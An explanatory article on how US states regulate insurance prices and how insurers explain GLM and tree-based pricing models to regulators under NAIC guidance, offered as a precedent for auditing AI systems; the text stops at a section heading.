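# How insurance pricing models are explained to regulators, and what this offers as a precedent for auditing AI systems

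## How insurance prices are regulated in the United States

In the United States, a company that sells car or home insurance sets its own prices, but in almost every state it must file them with the state's insurance department. The documents it submits form a *rate filing*. The core of a filing is the *rating plan*, the full set of rules, tables and factors the company uses to calculate each customer's premium. Many of the factors are *relativities*, numbers that multiply a base price. If the relativity for young drivers is 1.25, a young driver pays 25% more than the base price.

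Insurers once calculated pricing factors by comparing losses one characteristic at a time. Today they take most of them from statistical models, and some have moved on to machine learning, so the officials who review prices have had to learn to review models. Insurance therefore offers a precedent for auditing AI systems, because insurers already explain their models to regulators in individual filings, and regulators have had to revise their questions as the models became harder to interpret.

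### Why the states do it

An insurer has to estimate what a policy will cost when it sets the price, because the policy covers accidents that have not happened yet and claims can take years to settle. Customers overpay if the estimate is too high, and the insurer may not have the money to pay claims if it is too low.

The states became responsible for regulating those estimates in 1869, when the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that insurance was not interstate commerce. Two years later, the state commissioners formed a national convention, now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024) still treats *Paul v. Virginia* as the origin of state regulation. By 1920, more than half of the states regulated rates in some form. In 1944, the Court reversed its 1869 position, which put state regulation in doubt.

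Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, codified in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), the states regulate insurance, and a federal statute overrides their insurance laws only if it specifically relates to insurance. Federal antitrust law applies to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. Insurers pool their loss data through shared organizations, which would violate antitrust law without active state regulation, according to the NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, so insurers also had a reason to accept rating laws. The NAIC adopted a model law in 1946, and by 1948 every state had enacted a rating law, typically based on it.

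The NAIC has no regulatory power over insurers. It is a non-profit organization that assists its members, the state regulators, and its model laws bind insurers only in states that enact them. Its staff review pricing models for states that ask, but according to a draft manual for that work (NAIC, 2025), they assume no regulatory authority, send insurers no objections and do not recommend that a state accept or reject a model. The NAIC's main guidance on the subject, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), states that it cannot change the legal standards for approving rating plans. An insurer that ignores a question from that guidance breaks no NAIC rule, but a state official, who does have legal power, may find its filing unsupported.

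### The legal standard

Most state rating laws require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Where a state has not defined these terms exactly, regulators generally follow the interpretation in the NAIC's handbook.

A rate is *excessive* if it brings in more than the company needs for an acceptable profit. Suppose an insurer expects $70 of claims and $25 of expenses on each policy, and a profit of $5 is acceptable. It could charge $100, but $130 would be excessive unless the filing supported higher costs. (In some states, the law deems no rate excessive as long as the market is competitive.) A rate is *inadequate* if continuing to charge it would threaten the company's solvency. If the same insurer charged $80 to win customers from its rivals, the rate would be inadequate because the insurer would expect to lose $15 on every policy. Claims that turn out lower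 or higher than estimated do not prove that a rate was excessive or inadequate, because the original forecast may still have been sound.

*Unfair discrimination* is harder to define, because all insurance pricing discriminates between customers. Most states let insurers charge men and women different prices if differences in expected cost reasonably explain the gap, though a few forbid the use of gender or marital status in car insurance even if expected costs differ. An insurer breaks the rule when it charges different prices to customers with the same expected costs, or when it uses a prohibited characteristic.

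In 2013, Allstate filed a plan in Maryland for moving existing customers to new prices. The plan drew on a retention model, which estimates how likely a customer is to stay. According to Consumer Reports (2020), it capped discounts at half a percent, even for customers who were due thousands of dollars. Maryland rejected the plan because its limits on rate increases did not treat customers with similar risks equally. Regulators in Georgia, Utah, Colorado and Louisiana also rejected Allstate's retention plan. Ten other states approved Allstate plans whose public records mention a retention model. Those plans may have worked differently from the Maryland one, but the split suggests that the standard leaves officials a lot of room for judgment.

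In 1988 the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, adopted the principle that a rate meets the standard if it is an actuarially sound estimate of all the future costs of insuring a particular risk. Whether a cost-based price may still fall more heavily on one racial group than another is a separate question, which some regulators now examine with statistical tests of group differences.

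### When a regulator can stop a price

States differ in when the department can act. The definitions below follow the handbook, and the examples come from the NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025).

| Regime | When the insurer may charge a new price | What the regulator can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the department approves it, or after a set number of days without a refusal | The price, before any customer pays it | Pennsylvania, personal auto |
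| File and use | Once it has filed, in some states after a waiting period | A price it has on file, by later disapproval, in most cases for the future only | Texas, most lines |
| Use and file | At once, with the filing to follow by a deadline | A price that customers may already be paying | Arizona, most lines, 30 days |
| Flex rating | Without prior approval if the change stays inside a band | Larger changes, in advance | Oregon, commercial casualty, 15 percent |
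| No file | At any time | Nothing in advance; it can demand the insurer's records | Wyoming, competitive markets |

The time regulators have to review a filing matters more than what the system is called. Many prior-approval laws contain a "deemer" provision, which treats a filing as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within a set period. That period is often 30 days, so a reviewer often has a month to understand a complicated model or reject it. Michigan's system for car insurance is nominally file and use, but insurers must normally wait 90 days before using a filed rate, so the department sees the filing well before it affects customers. A state can also have several systems. New Hampshire applies file and use to personal insurance in a competitive market and prior approval in an uncompetitive one, and it requires no filing for large commercial policies.

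A regulator can object to a rate after an insurer has started using it. If a Florida car insurer uses a rate before filing it and the regulator finds the rate excessive, the insurer must return the excess premium. If the regulator finds the rate inadequate, it orders the insurer to file a new one.

Legislators are still changing these systems, and not all in the same direction. The National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) offers its *Property/Casualty Flex-Rating Regulatory Improvement Model Act* (2026) to states with stricter systems as an interim step toward open competition. Illinois is tightening its rules. In 2024 the NAIC's handbook still listed it as the one state without a rating law, and home and car insurers there could charge a new price first and file it within ten days. In 2025 State Farm announced an average increase of 27.2 percent for the state's homeowners. *Pritzker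 signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes* (Hancock, 2026) reported that two new laws will bar excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates for home and car insurance from July 1, 2027. Insurers may still charge new home insurance rates as soon as they file them. The state's insurance department will have 60 days from the filing to notify the insurer of a breach, according to Insurance Journal's *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes* (2026), and it can order rebates. Industry groups compared the result to California's system, but California makes most insurers wait for approval before they charge new rates.

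### What a filing contains and how it travels

Insurers send these documents through the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF), a web application that the NAIC runs and nearly every jurisdiction accepts. More than 7,000 insurers and other filers use it, and it handles over half a million transactions a year.

The NAIC's *SERFF State Manual* (2021) is a guide for the state officials who receive insurers' filings. A filing opens with general information: the product, the date on which the insurer wants the prices to take effect, and a free-text description. The rate and rule schedule contains the rating manual pages that the insurer wants to add or change, along with summary figures. These include the average change indicated by the insurer's actuarial analysis, the average change it is requesting, the number of policyholders affected and, where a state requires them, the largest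 and smallest changes. The insurer may request a different change from the one indicated, such as 8 percent when its analysis indicates 12. A separate section holds the supporting documents that the state requires, and material about a pricing model can go there.

A reviewer who finds a problem writes an *objection* to one item or to the whole filing. The insurer cannot see it until the reviewer sends an objection letter, which contains one or more objections and may set a deadline for reply. The insurer can send only one response letter for each objection letter and must comment on every objection in it, according to the NAIC's *Responses & Amendments FAQ*. The response can include revised tables or new exhibits. Once the insurer has answered every letter, the filing goes back to the state, where the reviewer can object again or close the matter. Some states add legal duties on both sides.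 Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Responding to objection letters* (2010), a rule for title insurance, the commissioner must give the reasons for a disapproval, including the relevant law, and the insurer must answer each objection separately.

This exchange leaves a written record, and participating states publish parts of it on a public website. State law determines what an insurer may keep confidential. The Markup (2020) was able to analyze Allstate's Maryland plan because the filing included customer-level data, which insurers typically keep out of public view. The NAIC is now moving states to a rebuilt version of SERFF. The schedule in the NAIC's *Modernization* put Arizona first, on October 19, 2026, followed by Arkansas in November and North Dakota on December 7.

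### From a formula to a premium

According to the NAIC, most of the predictive models behind car and home rating plans are *generalized linear models* (GLMs). They replaced methods that analyzed one variable at a time and could charge a customer twice for the same risk. If young drivers tend to own older cars, surcharges for youth and for old cars that are calculated separately will both include some of the same losses. A GLM estimates all the effects together and adjusts for the overlap.

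A GLM has a target variable, a linear predictor and a link function. The *target variable*, $Y$, is the quantity that the model predicts, such as the yearly claims cost of a policy. The model treats it as random, with a distribution from a standard group called the exponential family. The *linear predictor* is a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics, $\eta = X\beta$, where $X$ holds the characteristics and $\beta$ the weights, or coefficients, that the software estimates from past data. The *link function*, $g$, connects that sum to the expected value of the target:

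$$E(Y) = \mu = g^{-1}(\eta)$$

Insurers often choose the logarithm as the link, because it turns a sum into a product. Take a base price of $400, which already covers expenses and profit, and two characteristics. The coefficient for a driver under 25 is 0.223, and the coefficient for a car kept in a garage is −0.105. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each coefficient gives the relativities: $e^{0.223} \approx 1.25$ and $e^{-0.105} \approx 0.90$. A young driver with a garaged car therefore pays

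$$400 \times 1.25 \times 0.90 = 450$$

dollars. An older driver with a garaged car pays $360. The surcharge for youth is 25 percent whatever the other characteristics are, unless the modeler deliberately adds a term for a combination, such as young drivers in sports cars. The insurer may also file a relativity that differs from the model's estimate, say 1.20 in place of 1.25, so a reviewer has to look at the selected factor as well as the fitted one.

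A *decision tree* splits policies by a series of yes-or-no tests (is the driver under 25? does the car have more than 200 horsepower?) until each policy lands in a small group, then predicts the average loss of that group. A single small tree is easy to read, but its predictions are crude. *Tree-based models* combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the data, while a gradient boosting machine adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. With hundreds of trees, the effect of being under 25 can't be summarized in a single number, because it can depend on the car, the mileage and everything else in the model.

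A *neural network* consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often many thousands of them, to reduce the error of the final prediction. A GLM with a log link amounts to a network with a single unit, in which each weight applies to a characteristic that a reviewer can name. In a network with several layers, most weights apply to intermediate quantities with no obvious meaning. A network can produce the whole premium or serve as a *neural component*, which supplies one score (such as the condition of a roof in an aerial photograph) to a rating plan whose other steps are fixed.

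### Recomputing, understanding and justifying a price

A state official looking at the $450 premium might want to recompute it, which takes only the filed tables and some multiplication. To understand the premium, the official also needs to know which characteristics drive it, what data produced the 1.25 factor, and why young drivers should cost more to insure. Justifying the premium means showing that it meets the legal standard.

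With a GLM, the table that lets the official recompute the price also shows what drives it. Given a neural network's weights and the code that runs it, an outsider can reproduce every premium exactly without understanding why one customer pays more than another. In Maryland, by contrast, the regulator understood well enough what Allstate's plan would do, and refused it on that ground. An insurer might also show that a score closely tracks losses in new data without being able to explain the connection. This is evidence about cost, but it leaves open whether the score stands in for a prohibited characteristic.

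A 2020 paper by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) sets out best practices for reviewing pricing models. Reviewers should check that each input relates to expected losses or expenses and that none reflects a prohibited characteristic, and they should clearly understand the data and assumptions behind the model. They should also consider how an insurer could explain a jump in premium to an individual customer. For generalized linear models (GLMs), the NAIC turned these practices into a numbered list of *information elements* that a regulator may ask an insurer to supply. It considered GLMs harder to interpret than the one-variable methods they had replaced, and it expected random forests and neural networks to be even harder to review.

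## What an insurer is asked to explain about a formula-based model

The NAIC's 2020 paper is guidance, not law, so a regulator may skip items on the paper's list or ask for things the list leaves out. In states that approve prices in advance, regulators often required answers to many of the same questions before the paper came out. Regulators in other states can use the list to decide which parts of a model to look at, or to train new reviewers.

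The paper has four best practices for reviewers. They should check that rates meet the legal standard, understand the data and the model clearly, evaluate how the model fits into the rating plan and whether it improves the plan, and leave room for competition and innovation. The last of these means accepting new kinds of model that comply with the law, protecting confidential material and finishing reviews promptly. The numbered elements are in an appendix on GLMs for car and home insurance.

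### Seventy-nine elements in four levels

Hintikka, Darby and Stolyarov (2021), three state regulators who presented the paper, count 79 elements. Eighteen concern the model's input data, 36 concern how the model is built, and 25 concern the filed rating plan. The last three elements remind regulators to work efficiently and know their own state's law. Each element has a level of importance, which indicates when a regulator is likely to need the answer.

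| Level | When a regulator needs the information | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | 33 | Data sources, definitions of variables, significance tests |
| 2 | To continue with any but the most basic models | 23 | Stability over time, effect on existing customers' premiums |
| 3 | When answers at levels 1 and 2 have left a concern unresolved | 15 | Rational explanation of each variable |
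| 4 | When there are serious concerns that the rates break the legal standard | 8 | Rejected variables, sample records |

Insurers should ideally include the level 1 material in their first submission. That material may be enough for a model that uses only the insurer's own data and only variables already in the rating plan.

The NAIC estimated that an insurer should already have internal documents covering more than half of the information. About a quarter would take minimal analysis to produce, and another quarter, or roughly 20 elements, would take deeper analysis. The paper gives no survey or calculation for this estimate. The levels do reduce the burden, because a regulator with no concerns has little reason to ask for the 23 elements at levels 3 and 4.

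### Where a variable comes from

Suppose a car insurer wants to charge drivers more if they have changed address in the past year. It buys address histories from a data company, adds a "recent mover" variable to its GLM, and gets a relativity of 1.25.

The review starts with the source of the data (element A.1.a). The regulator asks who supplied the address histories and what the insurer did to verify that they are accurate, complete and free of any obvious correlation with protected groups. The regulator also asks whether the histories are covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the use of consumer information. If the insurer built the model on national data, it should explain why the results make sense for this state (A.1.c). A customer may also need a way to check and correct the record (C.7.h), since the customer would pay more if the data company wrongly recorded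 a move.

The insurer then supplies a data dictionary (B.3.a), which gives the name, type, definition and use of every variable in words rather than programming code. A variable's definition can change who pays a surcharge. For example, "recent mover" could mean someone who moved in the 12 months before the policy starts or before each renewal, and it might or might not include someone who moved within the same building.

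Some customers will have no address history, so the regulator asks how the modeler handled missing values (A.3.d). In their 2025 draft checklist for GLMs, the NAIC's staff also ask what happens when a value is missing at the time of pricing, and whether the insurer then applies a special factor.

Those factors can be large. In November 2025 the task force responsible for the 2020 paper discussed insurers that price some customers as "unknown". According to the minutes, the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025), Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania described a filing in which the insurer proposed to use a vendor's score even though the vendor could not supply it for 45 percent of policies. In another filing, the rate for customers whose territory was "unknown" was more than 1,000 percent higher than for known territories, and the insurer removed it only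 after the state raised the issue three times. McKenney wanted common limits on the practice, but Missouri's representative thought each state should make its own policy.

### How the variable got into the model

Under element B.4.b, the regulator reviews significance tests for every variable to see how strongly the data support it. The usual measure is the *p-value*, the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the observed one if the variable had no real connection to losses. The NAIC considers p-values above 5 percent large and advises regulators to question them, though business judgment can sometimes justify keeping the variable.

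Say the recent-mover variable has a p-value of 0.001, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its relativity runs from 1.09 to 1.43. This is strong evidence if the insurer tested only that variable. It is much weaker if the insurer tested 1,000 variables and kept the one with the best result. An irrelevant variable has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching a p-value of 0.001 or lower, so among 1,000 irrelevant variables the expected number that do so is

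$$1000 \times 0.001 = 1$$

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such result is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the same search would turn up about 50 irrelevant variables.

Running many tests and reporting only the successes is called *data dredging*. The NAIC uses the same example of 1,000 variables and calls the evidence for the selected variable "far, far weaker" than for a variable tested alone. A reviewer can't interpret a p-value without knowing how many candidates the insurer tried. Yet the p-values are at level 1, while the list of rejected variables (B.3.b) is at level 4, which regulators request only after serious concerns arise.

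Element B.1.g, which is at level 1, partly closes this gap by covering how the insurer selected its variables. The insurer's account *may* include how many variables it considered and how many remained, but it does not have to include either number. A regulator would do well to ask for both at the start, since the insurer can provide them with almost no effort. The full list of rejected variables can also show that an insurer dropped a good predictor of losses for reasons unrelated to cost, such as setting prices partly by what customers would tolerate.

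Testing the variable on fresh data also protects against dredging. Modelers usually fit a model on one part of their data and test it on another, the validation data. The regulator asks how the insurer split the data and whether anyone used the validation data too early (B.1.c). An irrelevant variable that got through the first search by luck has only a 5 percent chance of passing a test at the 5 percent significance level on data that played no part in the search.

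Even if an insurer checks its model on data that was not used to build it, a winter storm in the third year of a five-year dataset can distort both sets, so the regulator also asks how the insurer tested for stability over time (B.4.g). Old data may also describe conditions that no longer hold.

### The rational explanation

Under element B.3.d, the regulator can ask why an increase in each variable should raise or lower losses. The insurer answers with a *rational explanation*, which the NAIC defines as a plausible narrative that connects the variable with real circumstances or behavior that contribute to losses, in a way that a consumer could readily understand. The explanation doesn't have to prove that the variable causes losses, but it should give enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

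For recent movers, the insurer might write that people have more accidents on roads they don't know, which most readers would find plausible. Using data on murder or theft to predict wind damage would take more work to explain. According to the paper, an insurer that did this should provide support and a rational explanation.

Regulators can use the explanation to defend an approved price if a customer, legislator or journalist challenges it. The explanation can also make them more confident that a correlation is not a fluke, or specific to the insurer's dataset, or about to disappear.

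But explanations are easy to write. If the model had produced a relativity of 0.85, the insurer could have written that recent movers drive carefully because they don't know the roads, or that many of them moved closer to work and drive less. The paper says that a model's results should match the expected direction of the relationship (C.2.a), but no element requires the insurer to record its expectation before fitting the model. So in practice, the requirement mostly catches variables that nobody can plausibly explain.

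A regulator can test an explanation by checking what follows from it. If recent movers have more losses because they don't know the roads, the extra losses should fade as they learn the area, and should be greater after a move to another city than after a move down the street. The insurer could look for both patterns in its data. The surcharge should also end, so a customer recorded as a recent mover in 2026 should not still be paying it in 2031. Some insurers record a characteristic when they sell the policy and never update it, so the regulator asks which characteristics are not updated (C.7.f).

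An insurer that has no explanation doesn't automatically lose the variable. The paper says only that "greater scrutiny may be appropriate".

### From the model's estimate to the customer's bill

An insurer may file a relativity that differs from the model's estimate. The regulator therefore compares the current relativity, the one the model indicates and the one the insurer has selected (C.3.a), and asks the insurer to justify any adjustment between them (C.3.b). The insurer in the example has never charged for moving, so its current relativity is 1.00. The model indicates 1.25, but the insurer selects 1.10 because it doesn't want to lose customers.

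The selected relativity moved in the direction the model indicated. If it hadn't, the insurer would have to explain why the movement was logical. But 1.10 is 12 percent below 1.25, and insurers highlight every difference of more than 10 percent in the spreadsheet that the NAIC's staff ask for. The NAIC considers the reasons for these differences especially important when they affect one group of consumers more than another.

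A regulator with serious concerns can also compare the model's estimate with the raw loss experience of the state's customers (C.6.b). The 2020 paper gives two cases. If the raw data give a relativity of 1.5 and the model gives 1.25, the difference is plausible. Recent movers, for example, may tend to be young, and the factor for age already covers part of their extra cost. If the raw data give 0.7 and the model gives 1.25, the regulator may ask questions, because the insurer would be surcharging people who cost less than other customers.

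A reversal like this is possible, but only if the other variables have a large combined effect. In a model that multiplies its factors, the other characteristics of recent movers would have to make them about 44 percent cheaper to insure than other drivers on average, since $0.7 / 1.25 = 0.56$. In the plausible case, those characteristics would only have to make movers 20 percent more expensive. The NAIC adds that small reversals are less of a concern, and that a single state may have too little data for a reliable comparison.

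The last step is to work out what the change does to existing customers. The insurer recalculates the premiums of its current policyholders under the new plan and shows the distribution of increases and decreases (C.7.d). An insurer that introduces a new variable normally adjusts its base price by the average relativity, as McKenney noted at the NAIC meeting. If recent movers account for 20 percent of premiums, the average relativity is

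$$0.2 \times 1.10 + 0.8 \times 1.00 = 1.02$$

and the insurer divides its base price by 1.02 to keep its total income the same. The young driver with a garaged car who paid $450 will now pay about $441, or about $485 after a recent move. So a 10 percent surcharge reaches customers as an increase of 7.8 percent for some and a decrease of 2 percent for the rest.

The regulator also needs enough information to explain the largest premium changes to the people affected. The NAIC's sample template gives the example of an invented Las Vegas family whose $550 premium would rise by 30 percent. The age factor for a 25-year-old son adds $66, the collision deductible $61.60, the territory $27.10 and the model of car $10.29. The insurer then caps the increase at 15 percent, so the family pays $632.50.

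Caps like this one limit sudden price changes, but they also weaken the link between price and expected cost. The NAIC warns that some states may view caps as unfairly discriminatory, and Maryland rejected Allstate's plan because it limited rate changes. The elements also include a way to calculate any customer's rate (C.7.g), which is simple for a GLM and harder for other models.

### The dispute over causation

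Industry groups fought the requirement to explain variables before the NAIC adopted it. An earlier draft would have had regulators ask modelers to go beyond correlation and document their "basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) responded in March 2020 that this was a causation standard with no basis in law. It quoted rulings in which courts judged a rating factor by its predictive accuracy and held that it needs no causal connection to losses. It also argued that actuaries justify prices by correlation and that the line between causal and non-causal variables is ambiguous.

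NAMIC also objected to the procedure. State laws require agencies to go through formal rulemaking before they impose a general standard, and NAMIC thought the paper was probably a regulation that had skipped this step. (It made a separate complaint that the draft brought in a test for unintentional discrimination.)

The R Street Institute (2019), a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, had raised similar concerns about an earlier version. It accepted that a model's predictions should bear some resemblance to the thing they describe. But it wrote that causality is notoriously hard to prove and that the proposed standard could make modeling untenable. It also pointed out that the draft acknowledged going beyond the actuarial profession's standard for classifying risks.

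In the adopted text, the NAIC gave the critics much of what they wanted on causation. It wrote that considering possible causes may be relevant, but that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected". It put the rational explanation at level 3 and left the wider question of causality versus correlation for possible later guidance. It answered the procedural complaint by stating that the paper's best practices are not intended to create standards for filings.

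NAMIC has a good legal argument that if the legal test is whether prices follow expected costs, a variable that predicts costs accurately should pass, whether or not anyone can explain it. But insurers set prices for future costs, and a correlation in old data is only evidence about those costs. The strength of that evidence depends on how the insurer found the correlation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate variables really predict losses, and all 10 reach a p-value of 0.001. About one of the other 990 will also reach it by chance, so roughly one in 11 of the insurer's discoveries is false. If only one candidate really predicts losses, about half are false. A discovery is more likely to be real if there was a sensible explanation for it before anyone looked at the data.

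A test on fresh data detects chance correlations more reliably than an explanation does, so an insurer with a strong test could reasonably ask a regulator to accept it in place of an explanation. An explanation is more useful for judging whether a correlation will last, and it is the only one of the two that a regulator can give to a policyholder who complains.

Whether the procedural complaint applies depends on how each state uses the guidance. In February 2024, the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions (2024) included a rational explanation for each modeled variable in its own checklist, and a department that does this routinely asks a question that the guidance only suggests.

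### Trade secrets and raw data

The R Street Institute was also worried about the data insurers would have to submit. Under the draft, regulators could compare an insurer's data before and after cleaning. R Street believed the aim was to let them reproduce a model's outputs, and warned that submitting raw data could create security risks and break contracts with outside suppliers. It added that suppliers might withdraw their models if they doubted the models would stay secret. It argued that regulators should "focus on rates, not the models that produced them".

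The NAIC kept the comparison but placed it at level 4, and it asks for summarized data rather than individual records (A.3.c). It added that most regulators may never ask for this data and do not plan to rebuild any models. It could offer less on secrecy because state law decides what stays private, so an insurer that files the same model in 20 states has to check each state's rules. The NAIC acknowledges that many of the elements are probably confidential or trade secrets, but it warns insurers that a filing might become public.

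R Street supported its case with figures on *residual markets*, the pools that cover drivers whom no insurer will accept voluntarily. In the 1980s, these pools covered as many as half of car insurance customers in some states. By 2018, they held less than 0.1 percent of the market in 34 states. R Street credits better pricing models, including scores based on credit records. If that is right, it is a good reason to let insurers use models, but it doesn't show that explaining the models to a regulator would undo the gains.

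A regulator who looked only at rates would also miss some problems that the elements can reveal. In the example, the regulator would see a 10 percent surcharge for recent movers and loss data that appeared to support it, but would not see that the insurer had tried 1,000 variables.

### What changed in 2025

The checklist that NAIC staff drafted in June 2025 uses two categories instead of the four levels. The staff request "essential" information before they write a full initial assessment. They may need the rest only if something about the model looks non-standard. Several items rank higher than they did under the four levels.

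| Item | 2020 paper | June 2025 draft checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Rational explanation of each variable | Level 3 | Essential |
| Table of correlations between variables | Level 3 | Essential |
| Sample records | 5 to 10, level 4 | 100, essential |
| Guarantee to keep the modeling data for at least 7 years | Not listed | Essential |
| Rejected variables | Level 4 | Sometimes needed |

In the 2020 scheme, a regulator would typically ask for a rational explanation of a variable only if other answers had not settled a concern. Under the checklist, an insurer writes one for every variable before the staff begin their assessment. A list of rejected variables would help more against data dredging than these explanations, but regulators were still left to request it later.

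The NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025) includes the letters that insurers and regulators sent about the draft. NAMIC again objected to the requirement for a rational explanation. It wrote that insurers select variables for their correlation with losses, and that the requirement could bring subjective bias into the analysis because people can interpret a rational explanation differently. In the margin of the revised checklist, one reviewer disagreed with the objection and added that regulators wanted the explanation because of the 2020 paper. Four others agreed that the requirement should stay.

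NAMIC had more success with the sample records. It asked for 10 instead of 100, and the October revision lists 10 under "sometimes needed", evidently replacing the 100. An analyst at Minnesota's Department of Commerce asked what the reasoning behind the seven-year guarantee was and why the staff considered it essential.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade group, found most of the requirements feasible but too prescriptive. It objected to relying on p-values, whose usefulness varies with the size of the dataset. An insurer with millions of policies can get a tiny p-value for an effect too small to matter. Under the revised checklist, insurers are asked to show that a variable is significant in at least one of five ways. They can still submit p-values, or show that the model makes larger errors on test data when they leave the variable out.

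The task force adopted the revised manual on November 4, 2025, with one abstention, according to the NAIC's minutes.

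## How the requirements changed for tree-based models

Some of the NAIC's basic questions about a GLM depend on its coefficients. A regulator reads the coefficient for each characteristic, checks its p-value, and compares the resulting relativity with the one the insurer wants to use. Random forests and gradient boosting machines have no coefficients, so in 2022 the NAIC adopted a separate list of elements for tree-based models.

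### How many small trees make one price

A gradient boosting machine starts with the same prediction for everyone and corrects it in small steps. Suppose the average policy costs an insurer $300 a year in claims, but policies for drivers under 25 cost $400. The model starts at $300 for every customer, which is $100 too low for young drivers. The first tree estimates this error, and the model adds a fraction of it, set by the *learning rate*. If the rate is 0.1, the prediction for young drivers rises by $10, to $310. The next tree estimates the remaining error of $90, and the model adds $9. If every tree splits on age, the prediction reaches about $365 after 10 trees and more than $399 after 50.

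In practice, each tree uses several characteristics, and the prediction for a customer with characteristics $x$ is

$$F(x) = F_0 + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

where $F_0$ is the starting prediction, $\nu$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the number of trees, and $h_m(x)$ is the value at the end of the branch that the customer follows in tree $m$. If the model uses a log link, as many GLMs do, $e$ raised to the power of this sum gives the expected loss.

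A random forest is simpler because it averages the predictions of trees that the software grew independently. The NAIC actuary Sam Kloese illustrated this with two trees in *Random Forest Models* (2021). For a 22-year-old with no prior claims and a five-year-old car worth $15,000, one tree predicts $10 and the other $15, so the model predicts $12.50. Real forests contain hundreds or thousands of trees.

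A p-value in a GLM tests a single coefficient. In a boosted model, the "recent mover" variable might appear in 140 splits across 90 trees, raising the prediction in some and lowering it in others, so it has no single coefficient to test. The software chooses each split by searching many variables and cut-off points for the one that reduces the error most. An ordinary significance test on the chosen split would not account for that search, which is the same mistake as testing 1,000 variables and reporting only the best one.

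### What regulators asked before there was a list

Insurers were already filing tree-based models before the NAIC had guidance on them. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Machine learning methods getting approval in P&C rate filings* (2022) reported a search of filings from 2019 to 2021 for three terms. "XGBoost", a popular software library for gradient boosting, appeared most often, with 15 mentions. "K-nearest neighbors", a method that classifies a property by comparing it with similar ones, had three. The filings that mentioned XGBoost covered car, home, pet, livestock and mortgage insurance.

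The users included start-ups and long-established companies. Root, a start-up that prices car insurance partly on driving data, used a random forest to develop factors from characteristics such as the ages of the driver and the car. GEICO and American Family, two large car insurers, also referred to random forests.

Regulators came up with their own questions. Nevada's regulators asked American Family how important each variable was in its forest. Montana's asked XL Specialty for Shapley plots, which show how a prediction is divided among the variables. Illinois's asked whether a GLM could replicate the predictions of GEICO's forest, so that the company would not have to provide all 800 trees.

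The Illinois idea is attractive because a GLM fitted to the forest's predictions would give the reviewer a familiar table of factors. It works better if the insurer files the GLM as the actual rating plan and uses the forest only to find patterns. If customers still pay what the forest predicts, the reviewer has examined an approximation, which will differ most from the forest for unusual combinations of characteristics.

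The search counted words rather than models, so it would have missed an insurer that wrote only "gradient boosting". It would also have missed anything filed confidentially. The search ended in 2021, and later evidence is less direct. In 2025 NAIC staff thought tree-based models were common enough to need their own checklist, but still described most car and home models as GLMs.

### The 2022 appendix

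The NAIC's first draft, *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* (2021), covered only random forests. The final version, *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), also covers gradient boosting machines. It keeps the four levels of importance and has 80 elements, one more than the list for GLMs. Many elements appear in both lists, including the questions about data sources and rejected variables.

| Item | GLMs (2020) | Tree-based models (2022) |
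|---|---|---|
| Significance test for each variable | Level 1 | Not listed |
| Variable importance | Not listed | Level 1 |
| Rational explanation of each variable | Level 3 | Level 1, with a plot |
| Sample records with the model's output | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Everything needed to recompute any prediction | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Overlap between the model and its sub-models | Level 1 | Level 3 |

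Overlap between variables became a less urgent concern because a tree splits on one variable at a time. If two variables carry the same information, the tree can use either, whereas a GLM has to divide the effect between them.

Several new elements cover *hyperparameters*, the settings a modeler chooses before the software fits the model. Those in the next table are all at level 1.

| Setting | What it controls | The NAIC's guidance |
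|---|---|---|
| Number of trees (B.2.f) | How many corrections or averages the model contains | Enough to reduce the error to an acceptable level, but no more than necessary |
| Sampling (B.2.g) | The share of the data each tree uses, and the number of variables considered at each split | A common choice is the square root of the number of variables, such as 10 out of 100 |
| Maximum depth (B.2.h) | How many splits can follow one another | Eight or more is extremely high |
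| Minimum data per node (B.2.i) | How small a group of policies can have its own prediction | No figure, but the insurer explains its threshold |
| Learning rate (B.2.j) | How much of each correction a boosted model adds | 0.20 or less is common |

These settings affect what customers pay. A tree with a depth of four can combine four characteristics in a prediction and divide customers into as many as 16 groups. A tree with a depth of eight can divide them into as many as 256. The software finds these combinations itself, whereas a GLM contains only the ones its modeler added.

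The minimum amount of data matters because small groups produce erratic predictions. If a group has 20 policies and one of them had a $30,000 claim, that claim adds $1,500 to the average cost per policy. In a group of 2,000, it adds $15. An insurer that sets the minimum too low could charge all 20 policyholders more because of one claim.

This is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data that will not recur. The NAIC describes tree-based models as "notorious" for it, and asks for charts of predicted and actual losses on both the data used to fit the model and data held back for testing. A large gap in accuracy between the two suggests overfitting.

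Another element (B.4.g) is a plot showing that the model's error falls with each additional tree. This plot is of little use if the insurer draws it from the data used to fit the model, because the error on that data keeps falling as trees are added, even when the new trees are fitting noise. A regulator should ask for the same plot on test data. The error on test data usually levels off and may start to rise, so the regulator can see whether the insurer stopped at a sensible number of trees.

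### Variable importance is not a significance test

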